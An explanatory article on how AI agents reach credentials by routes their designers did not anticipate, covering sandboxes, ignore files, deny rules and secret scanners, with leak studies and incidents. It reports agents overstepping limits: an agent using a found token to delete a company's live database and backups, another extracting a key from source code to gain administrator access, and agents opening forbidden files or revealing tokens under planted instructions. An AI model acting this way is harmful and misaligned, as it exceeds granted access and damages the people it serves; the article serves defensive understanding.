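# How capable AI agents find sensitive data by paths their designers did not anticipate

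## Background: what an AI agent can read and where computers keep credentials

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by running commands, reading files and calling online services. People use agents to repair software, search documents and do many other things a person can do by typing commands into a computer. An agent needs access to a computer to do this work, and that computer usually also holds data the task doesn't require, such as private records or the password to a bank account. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it use a system. The people who set up agents try to keep credentials and other sensitive data out of reach, but agents have sometimes reached them by routes nobody had planned for. This happens mostly because of ordinary features of how computers work, many of which are older than language models.

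### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold, offers it a set of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the scaffold, not the model, carries out the request and then returns the result to the model as another message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this layer the "agentic harness". It includes file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains one action to the next.

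Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes that loop step by step. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The model chooses its next step and calls one or more tools. The scaffold runs them and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, which ends the task. In Anthropic's example, a user wants some failing software tests fixed. The model calls a tool to run the tests and gets back three failures. It then calls tools to read two files, then to edit one of them and rerun the tests, and finally reports that the tests pass. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls.

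GitHub, the software-hosting company, describes the same cycle for its own agent in *Agent loop*. On every call, the model receives the full history, including the results of all earlier tool calls. So if a command prints a password, the password becomes part of the text the model works from in later steps.

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to change the opening hours on the shop's website. The agent edits the page and tries to publish it, but the web server rejects the update because publishing requires a key that the owner forgot to supply. The model receives the error as text, like any other result, and has to propose a next step. It can stop and ask the owner for the key, or it can search the computer for one.

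The loop does not determine whether an agent stops or tries something else after an error. An error message is one more piece of information, and an agent that gave up at every error would be of little use for repairing software. Anthropic describes a similar situation, in which the scaffold rejects a tool call. Claude receives the rejection as the result of the call, and typically either tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying another approach can also lead an agent to search places its owner never thought about.

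### Inherited permissions

Whether the shop's agent can find a key depends first on which files it can open. By default, the operating system treats an agent the same as the person who started it. On Linux, every running program has numbers that identify a user and one or more groups. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these numbers when the program tries to open a file. A program that starts another program passes on copies of its numbers, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* (where "credentials" means these identifiers, not passwords). When the owner logs in and starts the scaffold, and the scaffold starts a command, the command has the owner's identity and can normally open any file the owner can.

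Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, states that the agent's access extends to "any command you could run". This arrangement is convenient because the shop's agent needs the owner's rights to edit the owner's web pages. An owner can instead run an agent under a separate account with fewer rights, or on a different machine, but must then work out in advance what the agent will need.

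Better storage can protect a secret only up to a point. Masaryk University's *Secrets Management In a Software Development Lifecycle* points out that nobody can guarantee a legitimate service access to a secret while denying it to an attacker who has the same rights as the service. The argument is about human intruders, but it also applies to agents, because the operating system grants access by identity, not purpose. If the shop's publishing program runs under the owner's account and can read the key without a person's help, then an agent running under that account can in principle read it too.

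Scaffolds add their own checks to those of the operating system. Claude Code, for example, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. It also has an automatic mode in which a model called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky. Many scaffolds also accept lists of files that the agent should not open. How well these checks work depends on whether the people who wrote them anticipated the agent's action.

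### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Unlike an instruction, it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. *Sandboxing*, from the makers of the code editor Zed, explains that the operating system blocks forbidden access regardless of which instructions the agent follows.

OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the sandbox around its Codex agent, distinguishes between two controls. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Inside the boundary the agent can work without asking, which is much of the appeal, since people who have to approve every small step stop paying attention to what they approve. The boundary also covers programs started by the agent's commands, so a test runner or an installer runs under the same restrictions as the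 command that launched it.

Sandboxes vary in how tightly they restrict an agent, though. By default, Claude Code's commands can write to the working directory and read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. With those settings, the shop's agent could not damage files outside the website's folder, but its commands could still read most of what the owner can. Anthropic warns in the same guide that an effective sandbox must limit both files and network connections, because an agent with an open network could send out whatever it read. Claude Code's sandbox covers only commands, while the scaffold's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead.

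### Where credentials sit

A program that logs in to a service needs the credential at the moment it connects, so the credential has to be on disk or in memory. Masaryk University's team concludes that someone with enough access can always extract it. Dedicated services for managing secrets help a good deal, because they can issue passwords that expire after an hour and they record who requested each secret. But a program needs a token to get into such a service, and the owner still has to store that token somewhere.

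The most obvious place for a credential is a settings file, which a program reads when it starts. Guidance from 18F, a former digital-services office of the US government, contrasts this location with less obvious ones such as logs.

Credentials are also commonly stored in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Any program it launches normally inherits a copy, as the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* explains. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes in *CWE-526* that these programs often don't need the value.

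While a program runs, its memory also holds the credential in readable form. Microsoft's *Secrets Management* adds that in some programming languages the value can stay in memory after the variable that held it is gone.

The remaining places are mostly by-products of ordinary work. A command history records what a user types, including any password typed as part of a command. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* lists it as an example of a place where people leave credentials by mistake. A log, a program's running record of events, can contain credentials if a programmer has the program record too much. A cache, which stores data so that it can be retrieved quickly, can contain passwords, according to *CWE-524*, another entry in MITRE's catalogue. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* tells researchers that deleting a file is not enough, because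 older versions remain in the software project's history. Colleagues may also have copies, and GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says that the clean-up involves coordinating with everyone who has one.

Agents add more places where credentials can be stored. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key can spread after a user pastes it into a conversation with an agent. The conversation history keeps a copy, and further copies can end up in logs, the agent's long-term memory, code it writes and error messages. The paper's five named authors work for a company that sells a product against this problem, but the copying follows from the way an agent's loop passes text from one step to the next.

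Moving the publishing key out of the settings file may leave copies of it elsewhere on the shop owner's computer. If the owner once typed the key into a command, or the publishing program wrote it to a log during a fault, those copies stay until somebody deletes them.

### Unanticipated paths

According to MITRE's *CWE-532*, logs often give attackers "an additional, less-protected path" to information. An unanticipated path is a path of this kind that the designer did not know about or wrongly believed was closed. The designer is whoever decides what the agent should be able to reach. For the website, that is partly the shop owner and partly the company that made the scaffold. Unanticipated paths arise in three ways.

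Sometimes the designer does not know that a copy of a credential exists. For example, the owner may have restricted access to a key without knowing that last year's log also contains it, so no rule protects the log.

In other cases the designer knows where the data is but mistakenly believes that a barrier protects it. According to the earlier version of Anthropic's sandboxing guide, if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A setting makes it stop instead. An owner who turned the sandbox on and missed the warning would be running commands without the protection they expected.

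Even when no copy of a sensitive fact exists, an agent may be able to work it out from other things it is allowed to read. Suppose the shop plans to open a second branch and has told nobody. The agent has permission to read the website's folder, which contains an unused map image, a draft page with a second telephone number and a banner set to appear on the first of March. None of these files mentions the plan, but the agent can infer it from all three together. Inference of this kind exposes facts more than credentials, since nobody can deduce a long random key from other files.

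These cases call for different remedies. An owner can deal with unknown copies of a key by finding and deleting them, or by replacing the key so that old copies stop working. A barrier that might not hold needs to be tested. Neither remedy helps against inference, because there is no file to delete and every access was permitted. The first two cases can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because they differ in what the designer believed at the time, and incident reports do not always record that.

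### Capability, propensity and use

An agent will not necessarily take a path just because it exists. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how often it does something it can do when nobody asked it to. The shop's agent has the relevant capability if it would find the publishing key when the owner told it to search. Its propensity is how often it searches when the owner has only asked for new opening hours.

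Capability and propensity can vary independently. A very capable model might stop and ask every time, while a weak one might search the whole disk and find nothing. They also need different tests. To measure capability, a researcher tells the model exactly what to retrieve and gives it a fair chance, because a test reveals little about what a model can do if the model isn't trying. To measure propensity, the researcher gives the model an ordinary task with an obstacle and a way around it, then counts how often the model takes that way over many runs. Even a low rate can matter at scale. An agent that went looking for sensitive data in one of every thousand sessions would do so about a thousand times in a million sessions.

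Finding a credential is also different from using it. The shop's agent might open a log to learn why publishing failed and find the key there. It uses the key only if it then logs in to the server with it. Whether that would be wrong depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the owner allowed. Using the key to the shop's own website for a task the owner requested is less serious than using a key to the shop's payment account. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents use the credentials they find, and the results depend heavily on how they define use.

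An agent that finds a key can create a risk even if it never uses it. Claude Code saves every message and tool result to a plain text file on the user's computer, so a key that appears in a command's output is also copied to that file. Kenney and colleagues point out that someone who obtains a long-lived token can use it well outside the session in which it leaked. An owner who learns that an agent has displayed a key would do well to replace it, even if the agent behaved properly.

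Much of the published evidence on capability comes from capture-the-flag tests (CTFs), security exercises originally designed for people. The solver must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a target system by exploiting a weakness that the exercise's author built into it. Grading is simple because it checks only whether the solver produces the right string, not how the solver found it. A solver can therefore score full marks without exploiting the intended weakness if the author left a second copy of the flag somewhere.

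A researcher could turn the shop's website into such a test by placing a flag on the server and telling the agent to fetch it. Success would show that the agent can get in, but not how often it would try to if it were asked only to change the opening hours.

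## Excluding data by name or pattern: how it works and what it leaves uncovered

Pattern-based exclusion blocks or hides data whose file name, variable name or text matches a list written in advance. The shop owner could try to keep the publishing key from the agent this way. An entry on the list can be an exact name or a pattern with wildcards that matches many names, such as every file name ending in ".key".

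A person can write an exclusion list in minutes, a colleague can read it and see what it should protect, and comparing a name with the list usually takes a computer almost no time. A list also prevents accidents. For example, an agent searching every file in the website's folder for the old opening hours could turn up the key without looking for it, and one line in the list is enough to stop that.

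Depending on which part of the software checks it, the list may protect the key only against accidents. The main kinds of exclusion are ignore files, deny rules on the agent's tools, filters on environment variables, and scanners that look for text resembling credentials.

### Ignore files

An ignore file is a plain text file in a project's folder that lists files a program should skip. The idea comes from Git, which records versions of a project and leaves out the listed files. In an agent's scaffold, the built-in file tools check each path against the list when the agent lists a folder, searches it or opens a file. The tools check only a file's name and location, so the agent can still read a key pasted into a file with an ordinary name.

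Docker's *Ignoring files* describes a fairly thorough version of this kind of exclusion, for agents that run on Docker's tools. Files on the ignore list don't appear in listings or searches, and the tools refuse to read or change them. The software works out a file's real location before comparing its path with the list, so writing the path another way doesn't get around the exclusion. It also hides the ignore file, because the list would otherwise be "a map of what to look for", as an earlier version of the document put it.

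Docker says the list governs the file tools and is "not a sandbox." An agent that can use the shell, the program that runs typed commands, can still open an excluded file through another program, because the file tools never inspect those commands. Docker calls the ignore file a strong default and tells users who need a real boundary to restrict the shell or use a sandbox.

Git's ignore list gives even less protection. By default, Docker's tools leave the files on it out of listings and searches but will still open one if the agent requests it by name. Docker considers this reasonable for clutter but unsuitable for secrets. If the shop owner had put the settings file only on Git's list, the agent wouldn't find it in a search but could still read it.

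Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar gap. Cursor's *Ignore files* explains that the editor blocks its agent from ignored files, but terminal commands and external tools may still be able to read them. Terminal commands run inside Cursor's sandbox are an exception, because the sandbox enforces the ignore file too. Cursor explained this in a June 2026 forum thread, *Documentation feedback*, after a customer noticed the behaviour and asked for clarification. The documentation at the time appeared to rule it out, and the customer's company needed something it could rely on for security approvals.

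Cursor's security page promised a "best effort" to keep ignored files out of requests to AI models. Another customer, Kellermann, wanted a guarantee and asked in *Excluding files from AI* whether this meant that an ignored file might still reach the company's servers. The reply on Cursor's forum was that it did.

In the centrally managed version of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, administrators can write patterns to exclude content for one project, an organisation or a whole enterprise (GitHub, *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*). A change can take up to 30 minutes to reach editors that are already open. For a long time the patterns did not apply to agents. As late as August 2026, GitHub's documentation listed Copilot's command-line version and its agent mode in code editors as unsupported. The command-line version gained support in September, according to GitHub's *Content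 exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). That announcement doesn't mention agent mode in editors, so the older limit may still apply there.

Copilot's exclusion has another limit that is harder to fix with a better list. GitHub warns that Copilot may use information from an excluded file if the editor supplies it indirectly. A code editor reads all the files in a project to offer help, such as the description that appears when a programmer points at a name in the code. If that description comes from an excluded file, Copilot can receive some of the file's content without opening it.

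### The Register's test of Claude Code

Claude Code's users had reason to think that it, too, honoured an ignore file. In *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026), the technology news site The Register reported that someone had asked Claude how to stop it from reading a .env file, a settings file in which programmers often keep passwords and keys. Claude recommended listing the file in a second file called .claudeignore, and said Claude Code would refuse to read anything listed there.

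Journalists at The Register created a folder containing a .env file with sample secrets and a .claudeignore file that listed it. They asked Claude Code, version 2.1.12, to read the secrets, and it did. When they listed the file in .gitignore, Claude again printed the secrets and added a reminder not to publish them. When they instead wrote a deny rule in Claude Code's settings, Claude reported that the permission settings blocked the file.

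The .claudeignore file was almost certainly never a supported feature. Anthropic's documentation gives deny rules as the way to block a file. In July 2025 a user asked Anthropic to support .claudeignore, and users later complained in several bug reports that it had no effect. According to The Register, the claim that it worked came from Claude, which was wrong about its own scaffold. Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment.

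The test showed that people were relying on a barrier that didn't exist, and their mistaken belief created an unanticipated path. The successful result with the deny rule is narrow, because the journalists only asked Claude to read the file directly and did not report trying other routes.

### Cursor's change to its defaults

A barrier can also disappear after people have come to rely on it. In early 2026, several Cursor users noticed that its agent was reading .env files, which it had previously skipped. The cause, eventually established in the forum thread *Cursor reads .env files by default*, was that version 2.5 of the editor had emptied the global ignore list, one of Cursor's two default lists. That list had applied to everything, including the agent's file tools. The other applied only to indexing, the process that makes a project searchable.

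According to the release notes, the list was now empty by default "to fix sandboxing issues". In another thread, *Dot env files are being read by the agent*, a reply confirmed that the change was intentional and advised users to list the files themselves. Patterns that users had written still worked. The change affected users who had written none because the defaults had been enough.

Neither thread explains what the sandboxing issues were. One plausible guess is that enforcing patterns was slow. On Linux, Cursor's sandbox makes each ignored file unreadable individually, so a broad pattern may require searching a very large number of files before a command can start. The customer in *Documentation feedback* reported waiting several minutes for a trivial command and at first blamed a single wildcard. However, Cursor could not reproduce the problem, and the customer found no clear connection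 in a later experiment with several hundred thousand empty files.

In September 2026, Cursor's documentation still listed .env files as ignored by default. Either Cursor had restored the old behaviour by then or the page described only indexing. Users who want to be sure can add an ignore entry for .env files anyway.

### Deny rules

A deny rule is an entry in the scaffold's permission settings that names a tool and the files it may not touch. The scaffold checks the rule after the model requests a tool call and before anything runs. In Claude Code, deny rules override allow rules, so a broad permission can't accidentally reopen a blocked file. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that the scaffold, not the model, enforces these rules. If the shop owner only writes "don't read the settings file" in the instructions, this influences what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code permits.

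Anthropic's deny rules for reading cover the built-in file tools and some common shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading a file. They do not cover other programs that open files themselves. For example, the shop's publishing program would still read the key from the settings file when the agent ran it, even if a rule denied access to that file. The owner often wants this, because otherwise publishing would fail. But the scaffold can't determine from a program's name which files it will open.

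Anthropic addresses this gap with a sandbox. When it is on, the operating system enforces Claude Code's deny rules on shell commands and every program they start. But the sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic notes that it has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Its standard settings let commands read most of the computer, so the owner has to supply that list.

The owner still needs deny rules because the sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in file tools. A University of Vermont guide from August 2026 recommends administrator-set deny rules for files that Claude should never touch, because individual users can't override them.

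Even a rule of the right kind can point to the wrong place. In Claude Code, a rule that gives only a file name covers files with that name in the current folder and its subfolders, but not a copy one level up or in another project. A rule for an exact location on the computer has to begin with two slashes. With one slash, which is how Linux and Mac users normally write such a location, Claude Code looks for the file inside the project. The owner could write a rule that looks correct but protects nothing, and see no error until somebody tested it.

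Rules about the text of a command are weaker than rules about files. Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's details "fragile", because the same request can take many forms. Docker reports the same weakness in the permission rules its software derives from an ignore file. Those rules check the text as the model wrote it, while the file tools first identify the file it refers to.

OpenAI has been moving Codex towards rules that the operating system enforces from the start. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a test version of permission profiles, which let a user deny access to an exact path or to every file that matches a pattern. The rules apply to the commands Codex runs, which closes much of the gap that Docker and Anthropic describe. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, presents the profiles as a replacement for coarser sandbox settings.

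On Linux and Windows, Codex has to turn a pattern into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many levels of folders it searches. A matching file below that depth would presumably be missing from the list. An exact path avoids the search, but only helps if the owner knows where the file is.

### Filters on environment variables

Credentials in environment variables need a different exclusion method, because there may be no file to block. When the scaffold launches a command, a filter removes some variables so the command never inherits them. The filter checks only the variable's name, not its value.

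Codex has an automatic filter that removes any environment variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in upper or lower case. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains how users can add their own patterns. Vaughan (2026), an independent writer, reports in the guide *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* that the filter is on unless the user disables it. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* defines the setting but doesn't give its default, so a cautious user would set it explicitly.

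Three words cover many variables, since programmers tend to name credentials for what they are, but a name containing PASSWORD matches none of the three. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* that the usual names for database connection strings don't match either. A connection string is a single line that tells a program how to reach a database, and it often includes the password. The variable's name describes a database address, so the credential is visible only in the value.

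The filter can also remove too much. Vaughan describes tools that fail to log in because Codex has removed the token they need. The tools report only that authentication failed, not that a filter caused it. This is a security problem as well as an inconvenience, because the user may turn off the whole filter to get the tool working, and the unexplained error might lead the agent to search for a credential elsewhere.

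In Claude Code's sandbox settings, the user lists environment variables for Claude Code to remove before each sandboxed command. Anthropic notes that this affects only sandboxed shell commands, and provides a separate setting that removes credentials from every program Claude Code starts. OpenAI also lets the user list the variables to keep, and Codex drops the rest. Forgetting to list a variable then makes a command fail instead of exposing a password.

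### Scanners for credential-shaped text

A scanner examines the text itself, so unlike the other kinds of exclusion, it can find a key in a file whose name doesn't suggest it contains one. Programmers mostly use scanners to check a project before they publish it. A scaffold can apply the same technique to a tool's output and replace anything suspicious before the model receives it. In either case, the scanner can only find keys in text that passes through it, so one that checks project files will miss a key that appears only in a command's output.

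Some credentials are easy to recognise. Many online services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, so a short pattern can describe them almost perfectly. Passwords that people choose are much harder to recognise. A password might be a street name followed by a number, and nothing in those characters distinguishes it from an address. The scanner has to rely on nearby clues, such as the word "password" earlier on the line, which are often missing in a log or a chat message.

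Scanners also look for strings that seem random, since machine-generated passwords usually do. However, software projects contain many harmless random-looking strings, such as the identifiers that Git gives to each version. If a scanner reported all of them, the real credentials would be hard to find among the false alarms. But it will miss some credentials if it requires stronger evidence before reporting a string.

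Researchers describe this trade-off with two measures. Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that are correct:

precision = real secrets reported ÷ everything reported

Recall is the share of the real secrets that the scanner finds:

recall = real secrets reported ÷ all real secrets present

Precision and recall have to be judged together, because a scanner that correctly reports only one string can have perfect precision while missing most of the sensitive strings, and a useless scanner that reports every string in the project has perfect recall.

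In a peer-reviewed study, *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), Basak, Cox and colleagues ran nine scanners on a benchmark of labelled secrets from public software projects. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, followed by Gitleaks at 46% and an unnamed commercial product at 25%. Gitleaks had the highest recall, at 88%, followed by SpectralOps at 67% and TruffleHog at 52%. GitHub's scanner was not among the top three for recall.

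In a project with 100 real secrets, a scanner with the rates measured for Gitleaks would find 88 and miss 12. It would produce about 191 reports, about 103 of them false alarms. A programmer checking a project once before publication might accept that many false alarms. They would be a bigger problem in an agent's loop, where the scaffold might replace more than 100 harmless strings that the agent needed for its work. Developers of scanners for agents therefore have a reason to favour precision, and doing so usually lowers recall.

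Basak, Cox and colleagues traced false alarms to overly general patterns and poor measures of randomness. They traced missed secrets to faulty patterns, rule sets that were too small, and file types the scanners skipped. Some of these faults are fixable, and the figures are three years old. The figures also describe software projects, so the rates could be quite different for the logs and command output that agents read.

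One Claude Code feature uses text patterns in a more limited way. The owner names a credential file and can add a pattern that identifies the secret in it. On Linux, sandboxed commands then read a copy with a placeholder in place of the secret, and the scaffold restores the real value only in requests to approved services. This works well if the pattern is right, but if it matches nothing, the default setting skips the entry and commands can read the real file. Anthropic says the default suits credentials that may legitimately be absent, and recommends blocking the file when the pattern might miss a secret that is there.

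### How coverage falls as copies multiply

Each of these methods protects one copy of a credential at a time, but an agent needs only one readable copy. Suppose each copy of the publishing key has a 0.95 probability of being covered by an effective exclusion, whether or not the other copies are covered. The probability that all *n* copies are covered is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 for five copies and 0.60 for ten. With ten copies, there is a 40% chance that at least one is exposed.

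The 0.95 is an assumption for illustration, not a measured rate. To have a 0.95 probability of covering all ten copies, the owner would need to cover each with a probability of about 0.995, which means reducing the chance of missing any particular copy from one in 20 to about one in 200.

Treating copies as independent is a simplification, because they are often covered or missed for the same reason. A scanner pattern that recognises one copy of a key will probably recognise the others, since they all contain the same characters. Exclusion by name requires separate entries for a settings file and a log, because their names are unrelated, but an owner who forgets about logs is likely to leave all of them uncovered.

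The probability of covering every copy depends on how much the misses overlap. If all the copies are covered or missed together, it stays at 0.95 however many there are. If the misses never overlap, it is 1 minus the sum of the copies' individual probabilities of being missed. The true value lies between these limits.

| Copies | All covered, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
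| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 |

For five or ten copies, the figure that assumes independence is close to the worst case. The list probably tends to catch or miss copies together, which would make the real probability higher. How much higher depends on where the copies are and who wrote the list.

A more serious problem with the calculation is that it gives every copy the same chance of being covered. The owner may be almost certain to cover the settings file but have no entry for a log they don't know about. If one copy has zero probability of being covered, so does the full set, however carefully the owner protects the rest. The probability for a single copy can also differ by route. An ignore file might reliably block the agent's file tools but not a shell command.

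## Copies of credentials in files, command histories, logs and caches

Credentials tend to spread beyond where their owner put them. Suppose the shop owner creates a new publishing key on Monday and saves it in the settings file, which the exclusion list covers. Publishing fails, so the owner types the key into a command to check that it works, and the shell records the command in its history. The owner then adds a line to the publishing program that prints the settings it has loaded, and the key appears on the screen and in the program's log. When publishing works, the program saves its login details in a cache to make the next attempt faster. On Tuesday the owner commits the website's folder, which records a version of it in Git, then notices that it includes the settings file and deletes the file from the next version.

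The owner has done nothing unusual, but by Tuesday evening there are at least five copies of the key, and the list covers only one. The shell's makers chose the history file's name, the log's name may contain a date, and the publishing program may have generated a meaningless name for the cache file. The old version in Git is even harder to cover by name. Git compresses it and stores it under a code computed from its contents, so a pattern for the settings file's name doesn't match it. Git will still reproduce the old file on request, and an agent may well look through old versions to learn why somebody changed a line.

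Copies also leave the computer, for example when the owner sends the key to a web designer in a chat message. GitGuardian, which makes tools for finding leaked credentials, reported in 2026 that about 28% of incidents began in collaboration and productivity tools, not in code repositories.

An agent can make more copies of a credential as it works. Docker describes an agent that is connecting a program to an online service and opens the settings file to find the name of the key. The key's value enters the model's context along with the name, and the agent can then copy it into a new settings file, a test or a commit. Docker also cites a GitGuardian finding that AI-assisted code on GitHub leaks secrets at roughly twice the usual rate. AI may not be the cause, since people who use AI assistants may be less experienced or may work on projects that need more keys.

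### Debugging messages in agent skills

The most detailed count of credential leaks during agents' work covers skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions, often with program code, for a particular job such as collecting data from websites. The code usually runs with the agent's own permissions. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills from SkillsMP, a large online marketplace, and counted a leak whenever a credential reached a person, program or channel that the skill's stated purpose neither declared nor required.

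The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP held in February 2026. They narrowed the sample to 8,679 skills by searching for words and patterns associated with credentials, then to 3,156 through closer static analysis, which examines the text and code without running them. In the instructions, they looked for passages that mentioned a credential close to a verb such as "send" or "store", or that resembled an attempt to manipulate the agent. In the code, they checked whether a credential went into a function that prints, writes to a file or sends data over the network.

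The researchers then ran each of the 3,156 skills in its own sandbox with Claude Code. They supplied fake credentials, each with a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to a particular skill. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing planted instructions to reveal a credential. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that showed signs of leaking in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with planted instructions. They confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the full sample.

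They judged that 83 of the 520 were malicious and that the other 437 leaked through carelessness. The careless skills contained 1,371 separate issues:

| How the skill exposed the credential | Issues | Share | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed it in debugging messages or other output | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Had it written into the code, documentation or settings | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
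| Passed it in the text of a command or web address | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Left it in a command history, temporary file, cache or Git settings | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the issues in careless skills and about 59% of all 1,708 issues when malicious skills are included. The category also includes responses from online services, although Chen and colleagues attribute its share mainly to debugging messages that developers forgot to remove.

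A printed message containing a key used to be fairly harmless on a programmer's own computer, where only the programmer would see it. But an agent's scaffold returns printed output to the model, which needs it to determine whether the command worked. The key therefore enters the model's context even though the agent never opened the file that held it, so a rule restricting which files the agent can open doesn't prevent this.

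One skill for Google's office services printed two login tokens this way. Someone who could talk to the agent afterwards could ask for them, and the researchers confirmed that instructions planted in material the agent reads could also make it reveal them. Chen and colleagues recommend that scaffolds remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model receives it. Such a filter would still miss passwords that look like ordinary text.

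The study also shows how hard it is to remove a credential after publication. Developers deleted keys from their skills when the researchers alerted them, but the same keys remained in more than 50 forks (other people's copies of a project), because forks don't automatically pick up deletions from the original. About 72% of the skills with a credential written into them showed signs of AI-assisted development, but it's hard to say whether that is high without knowing how common AI assistance is among all skills.

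The 3.1% is probably an underestimate for this marketplace. The researchers discarded 8,343 skills at the start because they contained no credential-related word or pattern, so their method, like an exclusion list, could miss credentials in forms they had not anticipated. They also analyzed code in depth in only two programming languages and did not trace credentials from one variable to another.

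Chen and colleagues may also have overstated the share of affected skills that leaked during normal execution, which they put at 89.6%. In their sandbox results, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified only because they leaked under planted instructions. The other 283, or 54%, leaked consistently in ordinary use.

### Roleke's test of coding agents

Agents also pick up credentials without a faulty add-on. In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) put realistic fake secrets into six open-source projects, where each project would normally keep them. Roleke then gave Codex and Claude Code five requests and recorded every message the agents sent to OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. A secret counted as leaked if it appeared in one of those messages.

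The first request was to look around the project and help set it up. Every agent leaked at least one secret in every project, on every run. This is unsurprising because setting up a project usually involves its settings files.

In the second test, the agents had to invent a task and carry it out, and in the third they had to add a small feature. Neither request mentioned settings, and the agents leaked less. With the second request, Claude and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, leaked nothing in one project. In each of the other five projects, every agent leaked at least one secret.

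Roleke then repeated the set-up request with an instruction not to leak secrets. GPT-5 leaked less, but Claude leaked more. The last request was to add a feature without leaking secrets or opening the settings files. Agents sometimes opened the files anyway, apparently losing track of the instruction partway through the task.

The models behind both agents run on their makers' servers, so an agent that reads a file has to send the contents there. Roleke was in effect measuring how often agents read credentials, and nothing in the test indicates that the agents used the credentials. The agents may also have taken the instruction not to leak secrets to mean only that they shouldn't publish them. The ban on opening settings files was much clearer, so the agents' failures to follow it are better evidence that an instruction alone is not enough to stop an agent from opening a file.

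This was a small, informal experiment with six projects and two coding tools, and the models are more than a year old. Claude's worse result after the warning could be due to chance. Roleke also promotes a product that removes secrets from messages to AI companies. The secrets were in their usual places, so the test provides little evidence about whether agents find forgotten copies.

One project was an exception. Its secrets were spread over several files, and agents leaked only one secret on average in the set-up test. Roleke suggests that the spread explains the low number. If so, the agents were reading what they needed for the task rather than searching for credentials. Scattering secrets might then reduce accidental exposure, though the owner would have more files to protect.

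### Agents that met an obstacle

An agent has more reason to search when it can't finish its task without a credential. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, describes such a case from 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

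The agent found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The next morning, customers came to collect rental cars and staff had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

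Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent used a long-lived token stored on the user's machine. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that tokens limited to one workspace or project already existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company extended this delay to deletions requested directly by programs.

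TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* puts more of the blame on PocketOS, for letting an agent work against live systems instead of confining it to a test environment. Crane says the task was in a test environment. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an agent can be assigned a task in a test environment while running on a computer that holds a credential for the live systems.

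Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards even if it doesn't describe what led to the action. The request that deleted the volume is much better evidence, and both companies agree on that.

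PocketOS misunderstood what the token could do, and Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token had it known. Even a careful owner might leave such a token off an exclusion list, because there seems little reason to hide a key they think only manages web addresses.

*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by the security company Irregular in March 2026, describes a simulated company network with deliberate obstacles, where agents based on widely available models did routine office work. In one test, a user asked for information from a restricted document. An agent tried to open it, was denied access and told the lead agent. The lead agent had instructions not to accept "no" and to have others work around obstacles, so it kept pressing the first agent. The first agent then examined the source code of the company's document software, found a secret key in it and used the key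 to gain administrator access.

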